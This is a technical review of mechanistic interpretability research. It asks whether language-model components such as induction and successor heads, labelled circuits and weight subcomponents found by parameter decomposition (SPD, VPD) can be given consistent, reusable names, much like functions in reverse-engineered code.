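Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, came to a more mixed verdict about a related distinction. Formal tasks test whether the form of language is right, for example whether a verb agrees with its subject. Functional tasks require something more, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box. They compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using EAP-IG to score the connections between components. They added connections to each circuit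 until its faithfulness reached 85 per cent, where faithfulness is:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the full model's performance, m_∅ is its performance when every activation comes from the altered prompt, and m_C is its performance when only the circuit keeps its original activations.

The overlap between two formal tasks was low, with a median Jaccard index of 0.15, and close to the 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. If models had a distinct language network, formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and little with functional tasks. Every circuit included every MLP block, and connections between these blocks made up most of what all the circuits shared. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone", and it is probably much the same infrastructure that Li and Subramani found. IOI, the coloured-objects task and the task with boxes had a higher average index of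 0.27, which fits Merullo and colleagues' result.

They then measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well one task's circuit performs another task when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the altered prompt. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 for mixed pairs, depending on which type of task the circuit came from. These scores are low, but a clustering algorithm could still use them to separate the formal tasks from the functional ones, and it separated them more clearly when the circuits were made of whole components or neurons. In the version published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them.

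Han and colleagues object that the "functional" category combines several abilities that use different networks in the brain. That could explain why functional tasks overlap so little, but not why formal tasks also overlap so little. Circuit size is a better explanation. Han and colleagues looked only at the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, while a circuit that recovers 85 per cent of performance has to include many units that matter less. Hanna and colleagues' component circuits covered about a quarter of the model, and their neuron circuits were closer to that size than to the few per cent needed for circuits made of connections. In Han and colleagues' own data, the top 0.05 per cent of neurons overlapped 5.4 times as much within domains as between them, but the top 5 per cent overlapped only 1.4 times as much.

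The choice of tasks probably contributes too. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks are versions of one problem, matching a noun to a word like "this" or "these", while Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks are more varied. The larger models may also separate their functions more sharply, but apart from the GPT-2 test, neither group compared model sizes on the same tasks in a way that would show this.

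The two groups' causal tests also measure different things. Han and colleagues tested whether disrupting one task's neurons harms another task, which it will if the tasks share even one crucial step. The other group measured cross-task faithfulness, which is high only if one task's circuit contains nearly everything the other task needs. Two functions in a program can both call strcpy even if neither could replace the other, so low cross-task faithfulness is weak evidence against a shared routine.

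## Does a shared component do the same job each time, so that one name fits?

A reverse engineer who labels a function strcpy expects it to copy text at every call. An attention head that appears in the circuits for two tasks may do a different job in each, in which case a name based on one task would be wrong for the other.

### Induction heads

The strongest candidate is the induction head. Elhage and colleagues showed how two attention heads in different layers can together predict "fox" given the input "the red fox chased the red". The first head attends from every token to the one before it, and so records at "fox" that the previous token was "red". The second, the induction head, compares the current token (the second "red") with these records. The record at "fox" matches, so the head attends to "fox" and copies it, which raises its score as the next token. Neither step depends on what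 the words mean, so the same heads should work on names, code or nonsense.

This makes them easy to find automatically. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the standard scan, which gives the model N = 1,000 common tokens and then the same 1,000 again. Each head's induction score is:

I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. At position 1,003, which repeats the third token, the formula counts attention to position 4. A head that always put all its attention on the counted position would score 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. The scan is close to signature matching, with an attention pattern as the signature.

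The score measures where a head attends but not whether it copies what it finds there, and that omission matters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to trace induction heads to the training examples that produce them, and did worse with a measure of attention alone than with one that covered the whole head.

Ablations confirm that models depend on induction heads as a group. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all of them while models were learning patterns in invented token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did only somewhat better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

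Individual heads matter much less. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five highest-scoring heads from each of several models. This cut the improvement a model gets from seeing text repeated by 3.6 to 63.7 per cent, with the smallest cut in GPT-2 Large, where other heads evidently do much of the same work. MLP blocks also contribute. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP block in the same layer as the best induction head harmed copying about as much as removing the head itself, or more.

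Attention heads look less specialised on ordinary text than on repeated nonsense. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended in 100 passages from novels, and sorted the attention into twelve operations. Excluding attention sinks, only 3.4 per cent of the attention went to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The median head gave 23 per cent of its attention to its most common operation, and only one head came close to performing a single operation.

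That is some evidence against simple names, but a routine can be well defined and still run rarely, and novels don't repeat exact phrases very often. Oskin also found 107 heads that favoured matching positions by a factor of at least three, and for 101 of them the preference grew when a longer stretch of text matched. But the best copying heads did more than look for the longest match, since a rule that did only that chose the same earlier occurrence as they did only about half the time.

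Early accounts credited induction heads with much of in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared them with function-vector heads, which compactly represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In all three models tested, removing function-vector heads hurt performance more on tasks taught by a few examples. Removing induction heads did more to reduce the general improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. "Copies what followed last time" is therefore a better name for induction heads than "learns from context".

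### Successor heads and copy suppression

Other heads had to pass a stricter test to get their names. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They passed each token's early representation directly through a head's weights and checked whether the correct successor scored higher than anything else in the same sequence. They called a head a successor head if it passed this test for more than half the tokens in a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. They found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

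On ordinary text, succession accounted for only 38.2 per cent of the benefit that the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B brings to the model's predictions. The same head also helps with acronyms, such as predicting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". In other cases it copies an earlier token or promotes a number larger than a previous number in the text, and 28.7 per cent of the benefit fits none of these descriptions. The name "successor head" accurately describes part of what the head does, but someone who relied on it would be wrong about most of the head's contribution.

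A head in GPT-2 Small has a name that covers more. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves room for "war". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested this description by deleting everything else the head does. They kept its output only from earlier tokens that the model was already strongly predicting, and kept only the part that lowers those tokens' scores. They then compared the damage with that from neutralising the head completely:

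effect explained = 1 − D(partial deletion) / D(full deletion)

D is the average change in the model's predictions, measured as KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. The result was 76.9 per cent, which isn't directly comparable with the 38.2 per cent for succession because that figure is a share of benefit sorted by type of text. The test also somewhat favours the description, because it keeps the head's real attention values, and McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

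Researchers studying indirect-object identification had already named this head a negative name mover. On that task alone, it seemed to work against the right answer. Researchers had to examine it on a wider range of text to see that its job was not specific to names.

### Scanning weights for known operations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this kind of scan to 20 operations, such as country to capital and verb to past tense. They multiply a head's output weights by the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, which gives a table of how strongly each input token promotes each output token. They count a head as implementing an operation if the right answer is among the head's top few outputs for at least 15 per cent of known pairs.

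The heads' labels predict the effects of removing them quite well. Removing the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B cut accuracy on capitals from 97 per cent to zero, while accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90 per cent. For other operations, the effects were less specific. Removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives also cut accuracy on the control tasks from 92 to 63 per cent.

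Many heads matched several operations. In the scan, the share of labelled heads with operations from more than one category fell from 38 per cent in GPT-2 XL to 11 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B, whereas *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, argues that larger models pack more functions into each head. The scan doesn't settle the matter, because a list of 20 operations can easily miss other functions. The method also leaves out the weights that determine where a head attends, and covers only operations that can be written as pairs of single tokens.

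### The same heads under a different question

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) directly tests whether an attention head's role changes with the task. Each prompt states whether each of three links exists in a small network with invented names: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One question asks whether the path from A through B to C is complete, and another asks whether A links directly to C. Both questions use the same facts, so any difference in the heads' behavior must come from the question.

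The researchers nudged one head's output and measured how later heads responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled the first head's influence on the third (from 0.0107 to 0.0238) and reversed the sign of its influence on the second. Influence patterns changed in all five models they tested, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

A second experiment used two simpler questions, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. The researchers took the average difference between a model's activations for the two questions and added it at layer 12 while the prompt still asked about Fact 1. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B then answered about Fact 2 on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers. Random edits of the same size did not have this effect.

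The table shows how much the output of two heads in each model changed when one fact switched between present and absent, before and after the edit. The values are mean squared changes, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 26 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, layer 24 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
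| Qwen, layer 32 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

Each of these heads responds about as strongly to the new fact as it did to the old one, so "responds to the fact in question" is a good name in both conditions and "responds to Fact 1" would be a bad one. On this reading, each head does the same job on a different input.

It is less clear that these heads select the fact. Nearly all the late heads switched, with a median of 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. Some earlier part of the model may therefore select the fact, with the rest only carrying the result. The individual heads also have little effect on the answer. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored one of them to its unedited output, they undid only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer scores.

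They also tested whether the edit changes the link between two heads. For each prompt, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a later head's response from a change in an earlier one, once with the edit and once without. The formula for the current condition had 53.6 per cent less error than the average of the two formulas in Gemma, but only 5.0 per cent less in Qwen. So using one description of the link for both conditions would lose much accuracy in Gemma and little in Qwen.

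### Heads that write a word for the task

A prompt can give a language model the same task through an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or through examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for "lexical task heads", which are attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task instead of giving the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 produces "cities" for both of these prompts. On average over 17 tasks, 73 per cent of the lexical task heads were the same for the two styles of prompt.

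The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on a prepared list for at least 10 per cent of prompts. But the researchers also showed that the heads' outputs are interchangeable across prompt styles. They averaged the outputs over one style of prompt and inserted them into a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. The model then did the intended task more often, whichever style the outputs came from. Outputs from a related task, such as naming currencies, did not have this effect. The heads recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, so they explain only part of how models represent tasks.

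The layer-16 head produces "companies" when the question is who makes the Mini E. Calling it a "cities head" would be the same mistake as calling a Gemma head a "Fact 1 head". The description "writes a word for the kind of answer wanted" covers both cities and companies, and the inserted outputs show that later parts of the model use that word. Another head, in layer 13, produces "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals.

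### ModCirc's vocabulary of labelled circuits

ModCirc is the most direct attempt to build something like a signature library for a language model. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted a vocabulary of small labelled circuits that work across tasks. An analyst who found one of them in a new task's circuit could then reuse its label. They set five criteria:

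| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Consistency | A circuit's labels mean the same thing in different tasks |
| Locality | Its parts are close together in the model and behave similarly |
| Reusability | It appears in the circuits of many tasks |
| Composability | When one circuit feeds another, their outputs share information |
| Globality | The whole vocabulary, and the number used per task, stay small |

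The procedure turns every task into multiple-choice questions and uses gradients to find the ten most influential parts in each layer. It keeps the parts that the circuits of two or more tasks share. A graph neural network then divides these overlaps into smaller circuits, with rewards for locality and composability. Finally, GPT-4o mini labels each circuit using texts marked to show where that circuit is most active.

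He and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter medical model, using four tasks to build the vocabulary and four new ones to test it. The circuits recurred, with an average reusability between 0.32 and 0.37, compared with at most 0.21 for the best alternative method.

The labels for ModCirc's circuits were about as consistent as those for random circuits. Consistency is the largest share of tasks for which a circuit's labels agree. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 for ModCirc and from 0.26 to 0.37 for randomly chosen circuits, and the two differed by at most 0.03 on any task. ModCirc's training leaves this criterion out because checking labels takes a lot of resources, but it is the most important of the five criteria for a vocabulary of names.

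One circuit is labeled as classifying medical conditions from symptoms and clinical information, and another as classifying and diagnosing them from symptom descriptions and clinical contexts. An analyst couldn't tell the two circuits apart from these labels. All the texts were medical, so the labels may describe the texts more than the circuits.

In another test, ModCirc learned a vocabulary for GPT-2 Small from four general language tasks. Its circuits included 23 of the 25 known components for indirect-object identification and seven of the eight for acronyms. According to He and colleagues, the labels match the known functions well, but this is generous, because one label is so broad that it could hardly fail to match. "Extracting and assessing contextual relevance" covers two heads that copy names and one that steers those heads away from a name. Almost the same phrase covers the heads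 that copy an acronym's letters. They also acknowledge that the vocabulary can't include anything the training tasks don't use.

### What a label's score measures

Most automatic labels are for single neurons or features. The usual method starts the same way as ModCirc's, with a language model that reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description. In OpenAI's original version, another model uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token in new text, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. EleutherAI's version gives the scorer simpler tasks. In "detection", the scorer judges whether a passage contains what the label describes. In "fuzzing", some tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that EleutherAI's version is about 150 times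 cheaper.

A high score can be weak evidence that a label is accurate. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 Small. Because of how the software builds these tests, passages where the feature is inactive carry 3.6 marks on average, while passages where it is active carry 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in inactive passages, was right 96.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. Language models that had read the labels were right 83.8 per cent of the time. On 500 new features, a counting rule that was not given that number was right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 84.4 per cent for the language models.

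The language models don't seem to have been counting marks, and Chen doesn't show that published rankings of labels are wrong. The labels also contain information about the activations. On passages without such cues, predictions from the right labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations, compared with 0.01 with shuffled labels. But an accuracy of 84 per cent is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label does better.

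Even a fair score would measure only how well a label predicts when a feature is active. A routine's name should also describe what the feature does to the rest of the model. Chen cites earlier work in which a label scored well but missed a neuron's causal role, and other work in which features from transformers with random weights scored nearly as well as those from trained ones.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses a more demanding kind of label, a short Python program that predicts where a head attends. A language model wrote the programs, and the researchers substituted them for the heads' real attention. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16 per cent on average. But many of these heads were probably attention sinks. In TinyLlama, deleting heads outright was no worse than replacing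 them with programs until about a quarter were gone. The programs also predict only where a head attends, so its original weights still determine what it copies.

For 95.8 per cent of heads in GPT-2 Small, the best-fitting program was written for a different head. This suggests that a fairly small set of descriptions might cover many heads, at least for attention.

### Functions with arguments

The function strcpy takes the text to copy and its destination as arguments, and its name describes the copying, which stays constant. Attention heads are similar because they compute where to attend anew for each input. The lexical task heads and the heads in Gemma and Qwen look inconsistent only if their names include the argument.

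A useful name would then have to specify what the head takes as input, what it writes, which later parts use the result, and when it is inactive. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that the field lists heads under separate names, like dictionary entries, which hides how they are related. Names with arguments would help show these relations, since two heads could do the same operation on different inputs.

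If a routine can take arguments, its description can become so loose that it fits every head in every model, as "does whatever the context requires" does. To avoid this, researchers need to identify the argument inside the model, change only that, and predict the new output. The successor head comes closest to passing this test. Gould and colleagues found directions in its input that represent a number's last digit, and "2", "32" and "February" share the direction for 2. When they subtracted the direction for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head's top answer among the ordinal words was "eighth".

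When the new digit was larger than the old one, the method worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but only 53 per cent for months. It did much worse when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger numbers, and it failed for days and letters. Mohapatra and Bassett's edit also changes something like an argument, but they fitted their formulas separately for each prompt. They propose testing the formulas on new graphs and questions without refitting. If the formulas still worked, that would be much better evidence for a fixed function.

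Different arguments don't always explain why a component does different jobs. The same successor head both adds one and writes acronyms, and no obvious change of input would turn the first job into the second. The head seems to contain at least two functions, so an accurate name would have to apply to part of it.

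## Can the weights themselves be split into separate mechanisms?

An attention head can be too large a unit to name, because one head can do two unrelated jobs, as the successor head does. It can also be too small, because a transformer can spread one computation over several heads. Neurons have the same two problems because of superposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting up the weights instead. They argue that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training stores whatever the network learns there.

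### Transcoders and feature splitting

The most popular alternative is to learn features from activations, as sparse autoencoders do. A transcoder also stands in for an MLP block. It takes the block's input and learns to reproduce the block's output using many units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. A per-layer transcoder approximates one block, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers.

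The researcher chooses how long the list is. With a longer list, these methods tend to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, "comma" might become "comma in a list" and "comma in a date". In the extreme case, a transcoder could have one latent for every text in its training data, and its latents would then describe the texts rather than the network.

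Braun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer that only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. The layer performs one step, but a transcoder can keep improving its score by adding latents for ever narrower kinds of input. The number of routines counted would then depend on how many latents the transcoder was allowed. The weights can't be split this freely, because the pieces have to add up to the original weights.

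### Splitting one matrix

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so it only measures how far the input points along a "read" direction v_c and adds that amount of a "write" direction u_c to the output. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

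Here is a small example, in which W is the sum of subcomponents A and B:

| | W | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Bottom row | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

Suppose the inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). A reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1.5, 1.5). Given the input (1, 1), A reads 1 + 1 = 2 and writes (3, 3), the same output as W. B reads along (1, −1), so it gets 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing. For the input (1, −1), A writes nothing and B writes the whole output, (1, −1), so each input needs only A or B, not both.

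W can also be split into its two columns, but that split is worse. On the input (1, 1), the columns contribute (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the output (3, 3) requires both. If the inputs were multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1) instead, the columns would be the better split. So the boundaries between mechanisms depend on the inputs the network receives as well as on its weights.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a good split. Two of these are that the pieces must add up to the original weights (parameter faithfulness) and that the network should need as few pieces as possible on any input (minimality). A and B meet both, while the columns meet only the first.

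Mechanistic faithfulness is a stricter requirement that removing the unneeded pieces, in any combination and to any degree, leaves the output unchanged. For example, a split might have two extra pieces, one that adds 5 to an output and one that subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant under a test that only removes them together, but removing just one shifts the output by 5.

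The last requirement is simplicity, meaning that each piece should contain as little machinery as possible. Without this requirement, the whole network could count as a single mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the need for mechanistic faithfulness with a sham decomposition. It has one piece for each text, built to produce the network's output on that text, and a last piece that makes them all add up to the network's weights. This split reproduces every output using one piece at a time, but reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails a test that also switches on pieces built for other texts. That test also discourages feature splitting, because several narrow pieces pointing in similar directions would together produce too large an output.

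### From attribution to adversarial ablation

In Braun and colleagues' original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each piece was as large as the whole network. A piece could therefore span every layer, but 1,000 pieces needed as much memory as 1,000 networks. APD estimated each piece's importance from gradients, much as attribution patching does, and kept only the top k. On the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, it recovered one piece per feature, pointing in almost exactly the right directions but about a tenth too short. It also separated 100 functions that another toy network computed with only 50 neurons. But it worked only for a narrow range of settings, and the researchers had to guess k in advance.

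Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced the rank-one subcomponents, which need far less memory. Their method, SPD, also replaces the gradients with a learned predictor. For each input, the predictor gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). Training rewards matching the network's output for any random draw and penalises high values of g. A subcomponent should therefore keep a high importance g only if removing it would change the network's output.

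SPD recovered the five features at almost exactly the right length. To test for feature splitting, the researchers added a step that passes two numbers through the toy network unchanged, and let SPD use up to 20 subcomponents to describe that step. SPD used two, the minimum possible.

SPD also overturned one of APD's findings. In the network with 100 functions, APD had divided the MLP's output matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly all in use on every input, which makes the matrix in effect a single mechanism. The researchers attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. They also say they were originally unsure which result was right, even though they had built the network to have known mechanisms. It will be much harder to tell a good decomposition from a bad one in a large language model.

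*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers, but random draws can miss rare combinations that break the output. If the output breaks only when 20 particular subcomponents are mostly off and 20 others are mostly on, a random draw will hit that pattern about once in a trillion tries. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 report, therefore adds an optimiser that searches for the values of r that do the most damage, and the split has to withstand these as well as random ones. The researchers found that without this adversarial training, they could make the model's output worse than random by removing only subcomponents that the method had marked as unimportant.

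VPD also penalises subcomponents that are in use very often. This penalty is meant to split up rank-one pieces that do two unrelated jobs at different times, since minimality alone does not favour separating them.

### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on ordinary text. They used VPD to split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which only about 10,000 had a noticeable effect. On average, the model needed 205 of those 10,000 at each token, or about 2 per cent.

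Those 205 subcomponents reproduce the model's behaviour only roughly. The original model's loss was 2.71, and the loss with all the subcomponents together was 2.72. With only the important ones switched on, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12 per cent of its training. The split also withstood only a limited amount of adversarial search. The search moved the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions were useless.

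The researchers compared VPD with transcoders by using each to replace all four MLP blocks at once. VPD damaged the model less than standard transcoders with the same number of active units, under three ways of counting units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas standard transcoders train only on each block's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. One set of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

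These transcoders had adapted to one test, though, because they were trained on clean inputs from the original model. When transcoders trained this way had to work with each other's imperfect outputs instead, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition, which is a good reason to think that its subcomponents are closer to the model's own mechanisms. However, the amount of training wasn't equal, since the published settings imply about 13 billion tokens for VPD and 500 million for the transcoders.

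To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one "intruder" that doesn't, and asked it to find the intruder. When they ignored causal importances below 0.1, VPD did about as well as standard transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Like most scores for labels, this one doesn't measure the subcomponent's effect on the rest of the model.

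The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted by a different criterion from the one that gives 10,000), whereas the number of latents that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

They also found that 57 per cent of the pieces from a small per-layer transcoder decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent for VPD. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because separate VPD runs resemble each other so little that many subcomponents may have had no close match at all.

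That lack of resemblance is itself a problem. The researchers ran each method several times on the same model from different random starts. They matched each piece in one run with the most similar piece in another, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs (1 means the same direction).

| Method and what was compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
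| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, standard training | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, standard training | 0.61 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.35 |

VPD's whole subcomponents score lower than their directions, partly because two subcomponents match only if both their read and write directions are similar. Runs on the same network still agree much better than chance, but far from completely. An analyst who named a subcomponent in one run might find nothing that fits the name in the next.

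Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct one. If so, networks differ from compiled programs in an important way, because a program's source code had one definite set of functions, even if compiling obscured them. Or each run may find a different imperfect answer, in which case better training should make the answers converge. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

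### Mechanisms that span attention heads

In attention layers, VPD splits the matrices of all the heads together, so a subcomponent can belong to several heads, and most subcomponents in this model do.

Several heads in layer 1 favour recent tokens, including one that gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token and would normally be called a "previous-token head". Using VPD, the researchers found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on nearly every token, whose interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. When they removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. "Looks at recent tokens" is therefore a better name for this pair than for any single head.

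The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, such as a comma or a full stop. The query subcomponent therefore takes part in two attention behaviours, depending on which key subcomponent it is paired with.

A more selective query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". One of its partners responds to "it", and together they pick out phrases like "it is". A name such as "detects 'it is'" would be slightly wrong, because the pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

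### The princess's crown

To see how subcomponents work together, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the words "The princess lost". The model predicted "her" as the next word with a probability of 0.586. They then pruned every subcomponent that this prediction didn't need. When they pruned without the adversary, only six remained, in two chains. One starts at "princess" and uses attention in layer 3 to carry the information that the person is female to the position of "lost". The other starts at "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

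The six subcomponents are not a complete explanation. By varying the others, an adversary could reduce the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005. When the researchers included the adversary in the pruning, 150 subcomponents remained, and the adversary could then reduce the probability only to 0.443. Many of the additional subcomponents presumably suppress other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much of the research on circuits has the same flaw, because it relies on masks that nobody tested against an adversary. These would include the weight masks used to find separate adders in small networks.

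The six may still be useful to someone looking for routines, since a library function counts as a routine even if changes elsewhere in a program could spoil its result. The six also predicted "her" for "The lady lost", a sentence they had not been selected for. When the researchers repeated the full analysis with "The prince lost", 95 of the 150 subcomponents appeared again at the same positions. These included the chain from "lost" but not the pieces that carry "female", which is roughly what one would expect from a shared procedure with a different argument.

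There is also some reuse between unrelated tasks. In layer 3, the key subcomponent that helps carry "female" from "princess" to "lost" also appears in the circuit that closes the bracket in "< u , v >", where it helps carry information from "u" to "v". But it is important on almost every token, so it may be general infrastructure, like the MLP blocks that appear in every task's circuit.

### Editing a subcomponent by hand

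*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a subcomponent by the direction it reads, the contexts in which it is important, and the direction it writes. These are most of what a routine's name would have to specify. We could test a name directly by using it to predict what happens when we change one of the three.

Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent in layer 2 that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". As they expected, the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

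The researchers also fine-tuned the model to make the same change, using LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a weight matrix. With 947 examples, the adapters had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With ten, they had fewer on text near the emoticons but more on text in general. The researchers say they deliberately chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents. The edit shows that one name predicted the effect of a change, but not how often that would happen with other subcomponents.

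### Grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms

Since a subcomponent lies within one matrix, it is closer to a single instruction than to a function. Finding something like a function means deciding which subcomponents belong together, and this step of the method comes closest to looking for function boundaries. In SPD's toy networks the right groups were obvious. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the model uses:

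cost = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

There are k groups. Group i contains rᵢ subcomponents, and the model needs it on sᵢ occasions. Each time, it takes log₂ k bits to identify the group, plus α for each subcomponent in it. Merging two groups saves bits if the model usually needs them together, because one reference replaces two. If it usually needs them separately, merging wastes bits on subcomponents the model isn't using.

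Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so that log₂ k is about 13.3, and let α be 1. If the model needs each of two subcomponents 100 times, keeping them separate gives a total of 200 × 14.3 = 2,860. If 50 of those occasions coincide, the model needs the merged group 150 times. Merging then gives the lower total, 150 × 15.3 = 2,295. If only ten coincide, the merged total is 190 × 15.3 = 2,907, so keeping them separate is better.

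The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, usually choosing one of the merges that save the most bits or add the fewest. It continues until only one group is left, then returns to the grouping it had when merging stopped saving bits. One of the resulting groups responds to opening angle brackets and combines a subcomponent from layer 1 with two from layer 2.

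This approach has an important advantage over looking for double dissociations when the goal is to find library-like code. A routine shared by many tasks would coincide with any one task only some of the time, so it should remain a separate group.

The researchers rarely used the groups, though, because they found single subcomponents interpretable enough. They did not carefully tune α, which determines how large the groups become. The groups were also hardly more consistent between runs than single subcomponents, with an average best match of 0.32.

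The method also counts two subcomponents as used together only if both are necessary at the same token. The query and key of an induction head work at different tokens, so the algorithm could easily put them in different groups. It would then fail to recover the best-known candidate for a routine as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and fixing it seems more urgent than tuning α.

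### Modularity, cost and open objections

All of these methods assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that without this assumption, nobody could divide a network into separable functional units. It is weaker than the kinds of modularity that researchers have looked for in clusters of neurons or on rotated axes, because mechanisms can share neurons and tasks as long as each is unused on some inputs.

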